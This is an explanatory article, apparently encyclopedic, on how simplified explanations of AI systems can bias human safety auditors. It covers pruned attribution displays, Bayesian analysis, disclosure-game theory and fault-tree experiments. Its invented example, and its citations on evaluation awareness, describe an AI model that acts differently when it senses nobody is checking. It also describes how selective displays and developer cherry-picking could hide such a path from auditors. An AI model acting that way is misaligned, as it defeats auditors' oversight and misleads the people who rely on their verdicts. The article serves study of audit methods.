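# Selection bias when AI explanations are simplified for human auditors

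## What is a human auditor of an AI system shown?

An explanation of something an AI system did describes its causes. For a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, a full account of a single answer would include billions of arithmetic operations, far too many for a person to read. Any explanation that people can read therefore leaves out nearly all of the causes, and someone or something has to choose which ones to include. That choice can affect a reader's judgment of whether the system is safe, even when every statement in the explanation is true. Selection bias is the systematic error in judgment that results when the causes shown are not representative of the whole and the reader does not correct for this.

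Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications and concluded that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and cognitive biases influence the selection. This usually works. An adult can tell a child why a bouncing ball stops without going back to the Big Bang, and according to *Explainable AI* (2017), listeners can typically fill in the rest of the causal story from the one or two causes they hear. But *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) says that a cause's relevance depends on the listener's interests as well as its statistical weight. An auditor checking for safety has unusual interests, because a cause that barely affected the output being explained may be the most important thing to know about the system.

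### What an audit decides

A human auditor judges from evidence whether an AI system is safe or fit for a particular use. Explanations are only part of that evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of a leading AI developer as an outside check on whether the company's safety and security claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. Auditors get deep access to non-public information for this check.

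An audit usually produces a limited conclusion rather than a flat "safe" or "unsafe". Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and give a sample conclusion for each. After three weeks of testing a system from the outside, auditors might report that they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. After some months with more access, they might report that they reproduced the company's own capability tests and that the company followed its release procedure. Customers, insurers and government agencies can act on these conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them.

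The level of assurance also determines how much of the model auditors can see. In a limited-assurance audit, they send the model prompts and read its answers and the reasoning text it writes before answering. Moderate assurance adds some access to the model's internals, and high assurance adds full access, enough for thorough interpretability research (the effort to understand what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does). The problem of simplified explanations therefore grows with the depth of the audit, because auditors have access to more material and someone has to cut more of it.

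SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a 4 December Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

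### From a computation to a verdict

By the time an auditor examines a language model's output, somebody has already chosen it from the model's many outputs. To produce that output, the input set off activity in one layer of artificial neurons after another until a word came out. A causal path is a chain of steps by which an input or an internal state affects the output, and a single output can have a great many of these paths.

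The raw activity is a mass of numbers, so researchers next extract features from it, commonly by training a second network. Features are patterns in the internal activity that researchers treat as one unit and try to label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such tools extract millions of them. Other software traces how the features influenced one another on a given prompt and can draw those influences as a diagram called an attribution graph. Researchers choose the tool and the scope of the search, but the tool's design also determines much of what can be shown. If the second network fails to reproduce some part of the model's computation, that part cannot appear in any display made from it. The second network may also contain features that do not exist in the original model, as Barez and colleagues warn.

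The output is still far too large to read, so it has to be reduced again. Barez and colleagues describe a workflow in which software ranks the features by importance, generates descriptions of them, runs checks and compiles a report. People set the scope at the start, review the rankings, read a sample of the descriptions (5 percent, for instance) along with any that the checks flagged, and decide what the results imply. This division of labour is sensible when there are millions of features, but it means that software does most of the selecting and people mostly see what remains.

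The selection rule is the procedure a program or person uses to decide which causes an explanation shows. The remainder is everything that affected the output but does not appear in the explanation.

The company under audit may also select what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-written summaries as one way for auditors to learn from material too sensitive to hand over. They also allow for shortened or redacted public reports, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators get the full text. The verdict the public reads may rest on a summary of a ranking that was itself based on an approximation.

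### Six causal paths, four on display

In an invented example, an AI system that reviews proposed changes to a company's software has just approved one. The extraction tool finds six causal paths behind the approval, which contribute 34, 26, 18, 12, 7 and 3 percent of the output. The selection rule adds paths to the display from largest to smallest until they cover at least 80 percent of the output. The first three cover only 78 percent, so the rule adds the fourth, which brings the total to 90 percent.

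The auditor sees four causes, which might be that the change passed its tests, that it was small, that its author had a good record and that the request came through the usual channel. A careful human reviewer might have given the same four reasons. The auditor does not see the remainder, which includes a path that responds to the wording of the request, at 7 percent, and one that responds to signs that nobody will check the output, at 3 percent.

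That smallest path is the one an auditor would most want to know about. Barez and colleagues list as one limit of ordinary testing that a model may have learned to recognise when it is being evaluated and adjust its behaviour. A system sensitive to whether anyone is checking may do well in every test it recognises and behave differently afterwards. The path's 3 percent share of this approval is also weak evidence of its share in the next one. It could decide a case where the other considerations are evenly balanced or the signs that nobody is looking are stronger. The auditor therefore needed the causes sorted by what they could lead to, but the rule sorted them by their size in one case.

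(The percentages are an idealisation. Causes in a real network can cancel or reinforce one another, and sometimes no division into shares makes sense at all. If two people win a bet only when both their coins land heads, to borrow a case from Miller, it is hard to say what percentage of the win belongs to either coin.)

Nobody in the six-path example acted dishonestly, and 90 percent is generous coverage. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 percent of a model's computations and announces that it found no "deception circuit", meaning no internal mechanism for deceiving people. Most readers would notice that 70 percent went unexamined. The six-path explanation leaves out much less, but the dangerous path is easily small enough to fall within the omitted part.

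### Four ways to make an explanation smaller

The 80 percent rule omits causes. In a diagram, this is called pruning, which means removing branches, nodes or edges to make the diagram smaller. Causes can also be selected by their apparent relevance to safety, but this can miss important ones too. In another hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, a safety team examines the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model has become safer. But the team never examined features with harmless-looking descriptions, which can also contribute to deception.

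A display that merges causes can account for the whole output and still hide one of them. For example, a tool could fold the two smallest paths into the 12 percent one and label the result "circumstances of the request". The auditor would then not learn that the system reacts to whether anyone is checking. Some merging is unavoidable. A network spreads what it represents over many components, and Barez and colleagues describe as inherently lossy the step from there to a causal model that people can read. How much that step discards remains unclear. They add that the level of description depends partly on the researcher's priorities, since two people can describe the same mechanism in coarser or finer terms and both be consistent with the evidence.

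The question can also shorten an explanation. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, which Miller calls the foil. A contrastive explanation cites only what makes the difference between the actual outcome and the foil. Miller's example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. In his simplified table of their features, a bee differs from a fly in its stinger and its extra pair of wings, so an answer to "why a bee rather than a fly?" need not mention the six legs, although the legs help to tell a bee from a spider. Similarly, an auditor might ask why the system approved the software change outright rather than approving it with a comment. If the 3 percent path favours both kinds of approval equally, the answer to that question properly omits it.

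The choice of which cases to explain can also mislead an auditor, even if each explanation is complete. Suppose the auditor studies only approvals from hours when a human reviewer was visibly on duty. The path that responds to the absence of checking would be inactive in those hours, so even perfect explanations of all those approvals could omit it. Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem at the scale of a company and call it "portfolio blindness". Developers run many models and variants at once, and an audit can establish that the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier internal tool goes unexamined. Even at the moderate level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues define, auditors assume that the areas they sampled are representative.

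### How true statements can mislead

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the system computed, and complete to the extent that it includes what affected the output. The four-path display does well on both, since every path in it is real and together the paths account for 90 percent of the output.

A false statement is a different fault from a selective omission, and it is easier to detect. Suppose the label on the largest path mentions passing tests, but the path responds to the length of the test file. The explanation is then unfaithful, and a researcher can show this by changing the file's length and observing the output. If the four displayed paths were labelled correctly, the same kind of experiment on them would reveal no error, and the researcher would have to examine what was not displayed to find the problem.

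If a tool instead dropped two of the six paths at random each time, any single explanation might be worse than the four-path display, because the tool could drop the 34 percent path. Over many explanations, though, the path that responds to the absence of checking would appear repeatedly, and an auditor who kept reading would see it. The largest-first rule drops that path every time it falls below the cut-off, so reading a hundred such explanations instead of one could make the auditor more confident but no better informed.

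Whether a lopsided display actually produces a bias depends on the reader as well. An auditor who knows the selection rule, and knows that 10 percent of the output is missing, can at least hold back. Barez and colleagues want reports to make this possible by stating their coverage: no deception circuit among the components with the top 10 percent of attribution scores, say, rather than no deception circuit. An auditor who sees four tidy causes and no mention of a remainder may well do what listeners ordinarily do and fill in the rest from what is there. In this case that means imagining more causes of the same sensible kind. The likely result is overtrust, the belief that a system is more reliable or safer than it is. (Overreliance, which user studies often measure, is a matter of conduct: accepting a system's output when it is wrong.)

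None of this requires an intention to deceive. Brundage and colleagues describe "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about the component it examined but wrong about the overall risk because someone mistook the part for the whole. One reason they give is that auditors easily end up examining what is most legible instead of what bears most on risk, often without meaning to. A company that did want to mislead auditors could exploit such errors without saying anything false. Brundage and colleagues say that a moderate-assurance audit can uncover cherry-picked test results. But they list selective disclosure in general only among the things detectable at the highest of their four assurance levels, which they judged infeasible in January 2026.

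## How does choosing what to show bias a safety judgment?

An auditor who sees nothing alarming in a four-path explanation still has to consider that an omitted path may be dangerous. The auditor can calculate the probability of this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. This requires knowing how common dangerous paths are in systems of this kind and how often the selection rule would show such a path if one existed.

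### The chance of danger after a clean display

Suppose that 20 percent of models have a dangerous path, and that the rule shows it in only 25 percent of those models because it is usually too small to be selected. Suppose also that every label is correct, so a dangerous path looks dangerous when shown and a harmless one never does. Out of 100 models, 20 are dangerous, and the display shows the danger in 5 of them. The other 15 produce a clean display, as do all 80 safe models. The probability that a model with a clean display is dangerous is therefore 15/95, or about 16 percent, which is only slightly lower than the 20 percent the auditor started with.

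An auditor who misunderstands the rule will overestimate how informative the display is. If the auditor assumes the four paths are a random sample of the six, a dangerous path would seem to have only a two-in-six chance of staying hidden. About 6.7 of the 20 dangerous models would then look clean, and the probability of danger would be 6.7/86.7, or about 8 percent. An auditor who thinks the four paths are the whole explanation will conclude that there is no danger.

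| What the auditor believes about the display | Chance that it would show a dangerous path | Probability of danger after a clean display |
|---|---|---|
| It could never show a dangerous path | 0% | 20% |
| It follows the actual rule | 25% | about 16% |
| It is a random four of six paths | 67% | about 8% |
| It is complete | 100% | 0% |

In general, if *p* is the share of models with a dangerous path and *s* is the chance that the rule shows the path where it exists, the probability of danger after a clean display is *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*). The same result is simpler in odds: the auditor multiplies the prior odds of danger by 1 − *s*. Here the odds go from 20 to 80 down to 15 to 80. (If labels can be wrong, *s* has to be the chance that the rule shows the path under a label that gives it away. False alarms on safe models would also change the sum.)

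The formula does not include coverage, the share of the output that the display covers. An explanation can cover 90 percent of an output whether *s* is 25 percent or zero. The auditor needs to know *s*, but coverage is the figure that a tool can easily report.

The error grows as the auditor sees more displays. An auditor who assumes the displays are sampled randomly and sees five clean ones from the same model will put the probability of danger at about 0.1 percent. If the selection rule drops the same path every time, the correct probability is still 16 percent.

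### A display and its selection rule

The same four true statements thus support different conclusions under different rules. The best-known case is the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car, and the host opens door 3 to reveal a goat. The chance that the car is behind door 2 depends on how the host chose which door to open, even though the contestant sees the same thing in each case. It is two thirds if the host knows where the car is and always opens a losing door that the contestant did not pick. It is one half if he opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to reveal a goat.

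Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, explain the puzzle by separating the fact that a message is true from the fact that somebody sent it. In their example, two of three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*, will die, and *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will. Suppose *a* knows that the jailer avoids naming *c* whenever he can. If the jailer names *c* anyway, *b* must be the one who lives, because otherwise the jailer would have named *b*. Prisoner *a* can therefore infer from a true statement about *c* that he himself will die, but only because he knows the jailer's habit.

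A reader can safely ignore the selection rule when the message was equally likely in every situation in which it is true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and Grünwald and Halpern show that it seldom holds. One reason is that messages can overlap. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which an outcome is a number from 1 to 6, and the speaker can announce either that it is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6. The speaker must make the first announcement if the number is 1 and the second if it is 6. To meet the condition, the speaker would therefore have to make both announcements with certainty when the number is 3, which is impossible.

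The six-path example fails the condition as well. Suppose every model, safe or dangerous, has four harmless paths of the kind shown. A safe model always produces a clean display, and a dangerous one does so 75 percent of the time. An auditor who noted only that the four harmless paths exist would keep the estimated chance of danger at 20 percent. That is slightly too pessimistic, because the selection rule had some chance of exposing the danger. Ignoring the rule therefore does not always make an auditor too trusting. The worry about overtrust also depends on whether readers tend to treat what they see as a fair sample or as everything there is, which experiments would have to test.

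The auditor may be unable to find out the rule. *Robust Probability Updating* proposes ways to revise probabilities when the process that selects the message is unknown. In the simple case here, the formula shows that as *s* goes from zero to one, the probability of danger after a clean display falls from 20 percent to zero. An auditor who cannot establish a minimum above zero for *s* cannot be sure that a clean display is any evidence of safety.

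### Why ranking by size is not neutral

When causes are sorted by the size of their effect, *s* is the chance that a dangerous path ranks among the largest on the outputs the auditor happens to read. That chance is low for a path that, like the 3 percent one, may matter only in unusual conditions. Sorting by size can therefore bias a safety judgment, even though it involves no opinion about which causes are good or bad.

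Averaging over many requests does not solve the problem. If a component completely changes the answer to one request in a thousand and has no effect on the rest, its average effect is 0.1 percent of the maximum. A component that shifts every answer by 1 percent of the maximum has an average effect ten times as large, so it ranks higher, although it may never change what the system does.

Researchers use rules of this kind to find circuits, small parts of a network that they propose to explain how it performs a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes several such rules. A program called ACDC removes connections one at a time. On one task in GPT-2 Small, an early, small language model, it kept 68 of 32,000 connections. Faster methods estimate the importance of all the connections at once and rank them.

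Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether such circuits also account for a model's mistakes. In their main task, GPT-2 Small reads a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, and it has to continue with the other. They ran each circuit with the activity of the rest of the network replaced by averages, and checked whether it chose the same name as the full model. Four circuits, one built by hand and three from automated methods, matched the model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong, where they mostly gave the correct answer instead.

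The hand-made circuit scored 0.956 on the usual measure of quality, where 1 means that it matches the full model's average preference for the right name, but it reproduced only 15.2 percent of the model's errors. Errors are too rare to affect this average much. In one test set of 26,000 sentences, the model made 225. Zhang and colleagues searched the omitted components for ones that would restore the errors. Adding 63 of them raised the match on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 percent on new sentences, while the match on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The search for components that sustained normal performance had missed these causes of error.

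The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits reproduce them less well than correct answers. On a set of multiple-choice science questions that Google's Gemma-2 often gets wrong, 38.4 percent of the examples used to find the circuit were errors. Yet a circuit with 1 percent of the connections matched 80.3 percent of the model's correct choices and 54.4 percent of its wrong ones. Some of this gap arises because a model that gets a question wrong has often nearly chosen another answer, so almost any omission can change the result. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, several gaps on the science questions narrowed, but the gap on the names task persisted for every circuit. One exception to the overall pattern was a circuit for completing a computer program's documentation, which reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

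These experiments show that a size-based rule can preserve almost all of a model's normal behaviour but lose most of its abnormal behaviour, which is usually what interests an auditor. However, a wrong name in a sentence is not dangerous, and the experiments do not measure how often such rules hide dangerous paths.

Effect size can also mislead when one component can stand in for another. GPT-2 Small has backup components that copy names when researchers disable the main ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because both have almost no effect while the main components are working. The proposed remedy is to disable the main components first and then see which other components' effects grow. A measured effect near zero therefore tells an auditor only about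 current conditions, and the component may matter a great deal after an update or in an unusual setting.

### What is an explanation worth to an ideal reader?

A biased belief does harm only if it changes a decision. If the auditor in the example wants to be right as often as possible, she should approve every model with a clean display, whether she thinks the probability of danger is 16 percent, 8 percent or zero. But if approving a dangerous model is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, she should approve only when that probability is below 10 percent. If she believes it is 8 percent when it is really 16 percent, she will approve the model when she should refuse or ask for more evidence.

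Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, build a general framework on this connection between information and decisions. They first specify what the decision-maker does not know, which actions are available and how good each action is in each case. The value of a piece of information is how much it would improve the expected result of an ideal reasoner, who knows all the relevant probabilities and always picks the best action. In the six-path example, with one point for each right verdict, an ideal auditor with no display approves every model and is right 80 percent of the time. With the display, she rejects the 5 models in 100 whose danger is visible, approves the rest and is right 85 percent of the time. The display therefore adds 5 of the 20 percentage points that a full explanation could add.

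Guo and colleagues first show that an explanation computed from a model's input and prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. The input and prediction fully determine the explanation, so it cannot provide any further information about the unknown she cares about. At best it repeats information she has, and a shortened explanation omits some of it. They conclude that anyone who offers such explanations is assuming that their recipients fall short of the ideal.

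Some readers get only a blurred version of the information in the input, and an explanation can make it easier for them to extract what matters. Others have sound beliefs but make poor decisions, and an explanation can help them judge when the model's prediction is right. A reader with no idea how predictions or explanations relate to the truth gains nothing from an explanation unless it states the answer outright. An auditor who knows nothing about the selection rule *s* is partly in that position, because the rule is part of what connects the display to the truth.

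(The result has a limit that matters for audits. It requires the input and prediction to settle the explanation completely. If the unknown is which of two models produced an output, the two could give the same answer through different internal activity. An explanation drawn from that activity could then inform even an ideal reasoner who had seen only the input and the answer. She would gain nothing only if she also had the model's internals and could work out all their consequences, which no auditor can.)

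Guo and colleagues applied the framework to a small simulated audit. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones, then assigned one of the two at random to each test prompt. The judge had to decide from the prompt and the output whether the model had learned from toxic comments. In some conditions, the judge also saw descriptions of the one to five most important features in the model's internal activity. Qwen3-14B, a language model prompted to act as a security analyst, made the "human" decisions in place of people.

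For an ideal reasoner, the value of the features rose until the display included three, then levelled off. Those three features alone held nearly all the useful information available. The simulated judge benefited much less. Compared with seeing no features, its accuracy was about the same with one or two, and higher by about 2 percentage points with three, 3 with four and 4 with five, the longest display.

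A short display can contain nearly all the information needed for a safety judgment. Three features were enough here, probably because training on toxic comments affects a model broadly and leaves traces in its largest features. A path that contributes 3 percent to one kind of decision would be much harder to detect, and the levelling-off at three features doesn't show that a short display would reveal it. A reader can also judge poorly despite having enough information. The fourth and fifth features gave an ideal reasoner almost no new information, but the judge still improved when they appeared. Material that looks redundant to the designer of a selection rule may help an imperfect reader. It is unknown whether human auditors would show the same pattern, since a language model may have different difficulties with a list of features than a person would.

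### Can a sceptical auditor force full disclosure?

When an interested party chooses what to show, rather than a fixed procedure, the unravelling argument from economic theory offers a reason for optimism. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller knows how many. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, since with three apples in it he would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Every vague statement earns him only the price of the emptiest box it could describe, so his best policy is to state the exact number.

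In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, and notes that such models also describe a regulated firm reporting to its regulator. If the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is bad, the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters. An auditor could likewise treat every unexplained part of an output as dangerous until the developer shows otherwise. If the unexplained part were harmless, the developer would then have good reason to reveal it.

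The argument depends on two assumptions that often fail in audits of AI systems. The first is that disclosures are easy to make and to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers would take years of medical training to explain to a patient. A developer may have the same problem, since it could release every number in the computation and the auditor would still not understand it. The second assumption is that the person judging the disclosure knows the other party has the information. A seller's silence about the number of apples counts against him because he has counted them, but a developer can often say truthfully that nobody has worked out what the remaining 10 percent of an output consists of.

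Readers also have to be aware of what might be missing. In the model in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014), a firm is less likely to disclose an undesirable property of its product when more consumers have never thought of that property. An auditor who has not considered that a system might respond to signs of being unobserved will not treat the developer's silence on the subject as a bad sign.

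The most serious problem for simplified explanations is the reader's limited capacity. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* observations. In one equilibrium, a stable pattern where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable observations. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported, but this suspicion no longer makes the salesman disclose them.

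Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, work out how informative such a report is. In their game, a sender draws *N* balls from an urn that is equally likely to be red or yellow. He shows at most *K* of them to a receiver, who guesses the urn's colour, and he wants her to guess red. Balls with the letter A make up 45 percent of the red urn and 10 percent of the yellow one. If he draws only one ball and shows an A, that is decent evidence that the urn is red. But a sender who draws 50 balls from the yellow urn will almost certainly find an A among them, so a single A shown from 50 is almost no evidence of red.

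The theory predicts a correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess of 0.48 when the sender draws one ball and shows it, but 0.05 when he picks one from 50. With three balls shown, the correlation is 0.70 if he draws three, 0.85 if he draws ten and 0.24 if he draws 50. It rises at ten because the yellow urn seldom yields three As in ten draws, so a sender who can show three probably has the red one. This advantage disappears as he draws more balls, and for any fixed number shown, *K*, the value of the report eventually falls towards zero. Similarly, an explanation with four causes picked from millions of features has little value if the person who picks them wants approval.

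Farina and colleagues conclude that a law requiring senders to disclose exactly *K* items does little when *N* is much larger, because those senders already fill their quota with good news. In the laboratory, senders with 50 balls used at least 97 percent of their allowance on average, and receivers still guessed too optimistically even though they knew both *K* and *N*. By the same logic, a standard requiring developers to list the top four causes of each decision would not stop selective reporting if developers could choose how to rank the causes.

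A fixed ranking program has no stake in the verdict and shows the same four paths however suspicious the auditor is. Her scepticism can correct her own estimate, but it cannot make the program show more. She should not assume the worst about the paths left out, as she would with a salesman, because in the first example that would mean rejecting all 95 models with clean displays to catch 15 dangerous ones. A developer who tries several ranking methods and submits the cleanest result falls between the program and the salesman. Each method might be respectable and have an *s* of 25 percent, but the chance that the submitted display reveals a danger could be close to zero. An auditor therefore needs to know who chose the selection rule and whether they had already seen what it would show.

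## Do people notice causes missing from a diagram?

An auditor can correct for omitted causes only if she thinks of them. In the 1970s, psychologists began using fault trees to test whether people do. A fault tree is a diagram that engineers draw to work out how something could go wrong. Branches connect the failure to its possible causes, and each cause can have causes of its own. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) shows a fault tree for nuclear waste buried in a salt deposit, which traces the events that could let groundwater carry radioactive material out.

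Engineers rely on such trees when a technology is too new to have an accident record, so a missing branch can make the technology look safer than it is. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables were not kept apart. A tree that treated the five systems as independent would have omitted this shared cause.

### The car that will not start

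In an experiment first published in 1978, Slovic and his co-authors asked college students why a car might fail to start and delay a trip by at least a minute. One group saw a full tree diagram with six branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. A seventh category, "all other problems", covered everything else. Two other groups saw trees that each had three of the six branches removed. Every group read in the instructions that the main categories probably did not cover all the possibilities, which was why the last category was included. The students then divided 100 failed starts among the categories they saw.

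The 93 students who saw the full tree put 7.8 percent of failures under "all other problems". They put 19.5 percent under the starting system, 14.4 percent under the ignition system and 5.1 percent under mischief, the three branches missing from the first pruned tree. If readers of the pruned tree had fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have put 7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8 percent under "all other problems". They put 14.0 percent there, so only 6.2 of the 39 percentage points from the missing branches, or about 16 percent, moved into that category.

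The second pruned tree left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. Students who saw the full tree judged the battery, a familiar cause, to be the most common. The share assigned to "all other problems" should have risen to 61.1 percent but reached only 22.7 percent.

| Readers of a pruned tree | Number of people | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" if readers had fully adjusted | "Other" as they judged it | Share of the missing probability transferred |
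|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first pruned tree | 29 | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students, second pruned tree | 26 | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics, first pruned tree | 16 | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Even these shares overstate how much the students corrected. Someone who forgot the missing branches entirely would still have to raise all the remaining numbers, including the one for "all other problems", to reach a total of 100. Scaling up the full-tree answers this way gives 43.2 percent for the battery, 31.6 for fuel, 12.4 for the engine and 12.8 for all other problems. The students who saw the first pruned tree gave 43.2, 30.9, 11.6 and 14.0. On average, they answered almost exactly as if the missing causes did not exist. With the second tree, scaling up would put 16.7 percent under "all other problems". Students gave 22.7 percent, so they did partly correct for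 the missing causes.

The mechanics in the table had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but the difference appears larger than that. The mechanics transferred 41 percent of the missing probability, compared with the students' 16 percent for the same tree. On these figures, experience helped, but the mechanics still failed to account for more than half of what was missing. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one, so a few unusual answers could have changed the averages considerably.

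A second study replicated the students' results. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree gave a lower estimate of the total risk that a car would fail to start, besides dividing the blame differently among the causes. An auditor's verdict is closer to the estimate of total risk, because she has to decide how likely a system is to do harm, whatever the cause.

### Naming a cause and describing it

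The amount of detail in a branch mattered little. When the tree only named a branch, people could accurately estimate how troublesome it would look with its details filled in. Splitting a branch in two mattered more. People judged that the same problems caused about 30 percent more failures when they appeared as two branches instead of one.

This fits a general pattern. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, explain that people usually judge a possibility more likely when a description spells out its components, and less likely when the description spells out those of its alternatives. When people judge several separate possibilities one at a time, the probabilities they give generally add up to more than the probability they give to all of them together.

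The full tree is therefore not a neutral standard. Pruning hid the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, but naming them separately in the full tree may also have inflated their share and so caused some of the gap between the groups. The experiment compared groups of readers with one another and did not check their answers against repair records. But splitting a branch seems to have too small an effect to explain the whole gap. Splitting raised judgments by about 30 percent, whereas the students with the first pruned tree would have had to more than triple their figure for "all other problems" to match the full-tree group.

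A very complete diagram can also alarm people unnecessarily. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience by listing the improbable ways in which radioactive waste could escape from a salt bed. The audience may instead be struck by how many things could go wrong. An AI developer that showed an auditor every conceivable path to a harmful output could alarm the auditor in the same way.

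Merging causes under an informative name is therefore quite different from moving them into an unnamed remainder. A branch labelled "response to signs that nobody is checking" might alert the auditor even if it doesn't explain how the response works, while one labelled "other influences" would not.

### Why does "all other problems" stay small?

Researchers have proposed three explanations, including availability and ambiguity. Under the first, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and they think of particular faults when they read "ignition system" but not when they read "all other problems." Under the second, readers may file a missing cause under a branch that remains. A student who seems to have forgotten loose wires, for instance, may have counted them as a battery problem.

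The third explanation is credibility. Readers may assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes, and a low figure for "all other problems" reasonably follows from that assumption. An ideal auditor reasons in much the same way when she takes the selection rule into account. If this explained the results, the students would be reasoning better than their answers suggest.

Dubé-Rioux and Russo argued for the availability explanation in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988). Russo and Kolzow then tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). They varied the credibility of the story behind the tree. Separately, they isolated availability by observing which causes people could generate, and measured ambiguity by observing how people sorted causes into categories. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of this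 kind, and that ambiguity adds to the error whenever designers cannot remove it from the causes or the categories. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree should contain, but the researchers could trace none of the shortfall in "all other problems" to credibility.

In an AI audit, the auditor may well be right to assume that the designer showed the largest causes. The pruned car trees, by contrast, omitted major branches that a largest-first rule would have kept. If the tool also reports its coverage, the auditor doesn't have to guess the size of the remainder. But she still has to imagine what it could contain, and if the availability explanation is right, a label like "other, 10 percent" will give her little help. The car experiments did not test this, because participants estimated how large the missing part was, not how dangerous it was.

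### Does it help to list more causes?

Causes may be missing from people's estimates because they don't come to mind, but asking readers to think of more can backfire. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found in one of its four experiments that people who generated more reasons for a failure assigned a lower share to "all other problems" than people who generated fewer. They found the task harder and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare.

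People who knew relatively little about the subject relied on how easy it felt to recall causes, while those who knew more relied on the causes they recalled. More knowledge also made people more accurate and less biased when branches were missing, although they still did not fully adjust. Listing many causes should therefore help an expert more than a novice, who may struggle to think of a fifth and conclude that few remain.

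It is unclear which of these groups an AI auditor would resemble. A mechanic with 15 years of experience has seen many cars fail for many reasons. An auditor may know a lot about how language models work but have seen few confirmed examples of a hidden cause leading to a harmful output. If she soon runs out of ideas about what the remainder might contain, it may only be because people have catalogued so few of these causes so far.

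### Hearing one side of a case

The students in the car experiment knew that their tree was incomplete, but perhaps they gave this little thought. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, made the omission much harder to overlook. They gave students short summaries of six legal disputes and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors, who were other students, had read both sides' arguments. Some of the students making predictions had too, but others had read only the plaintiff's or only the defendant's. Those who had read only one side were told repeatedly in the instructions that the jurors had seen more than they had.

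The missing arguments were also easy to guess. In one case, a drugstore had a union representative arrested for trespassing when he refused to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. Everyone read a neutral account of these events, and neither side's arguments added any new facts. A student who read only the representative's side, which argued that the store had changed its rules to harass him, could guess that the store would point to its rights under the union contract.

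Students who had read only the plaintiff's side predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, those who had read only the defendant's side predicted 9.5, and those who had read both predicted 11.3. In a separate experiment with 203 students, actors delivered longer arguments on video, and the gap between the two one-sided groups was about 5 votes, up from about 3.

One-sided evidence also made people slightly more confident. Brenner and colleagues asked the students for a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the real number of votes. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide for students who had seen one side and 11.1 for those who had seen both, even though the students who had seen both predicted at least as accurately. On video, the averages were 7.9 and 8.6. These differences are small, but people with less information should have given wider ranges, not narrower ones. Brenner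 and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mainly on how consistent the available information is. Similarly, an auditor may be more certain about an AI system's output when the explanation gives four causes that make sense together than when it gives six, two of which seem odd.

The bias was greatest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, and slight when the jurors were nearly unanimous. If audits follow the same pattern, selective evidence would have little effect on verdicts about obviously safe or obviously dangerous systems and would matter most in close cases.

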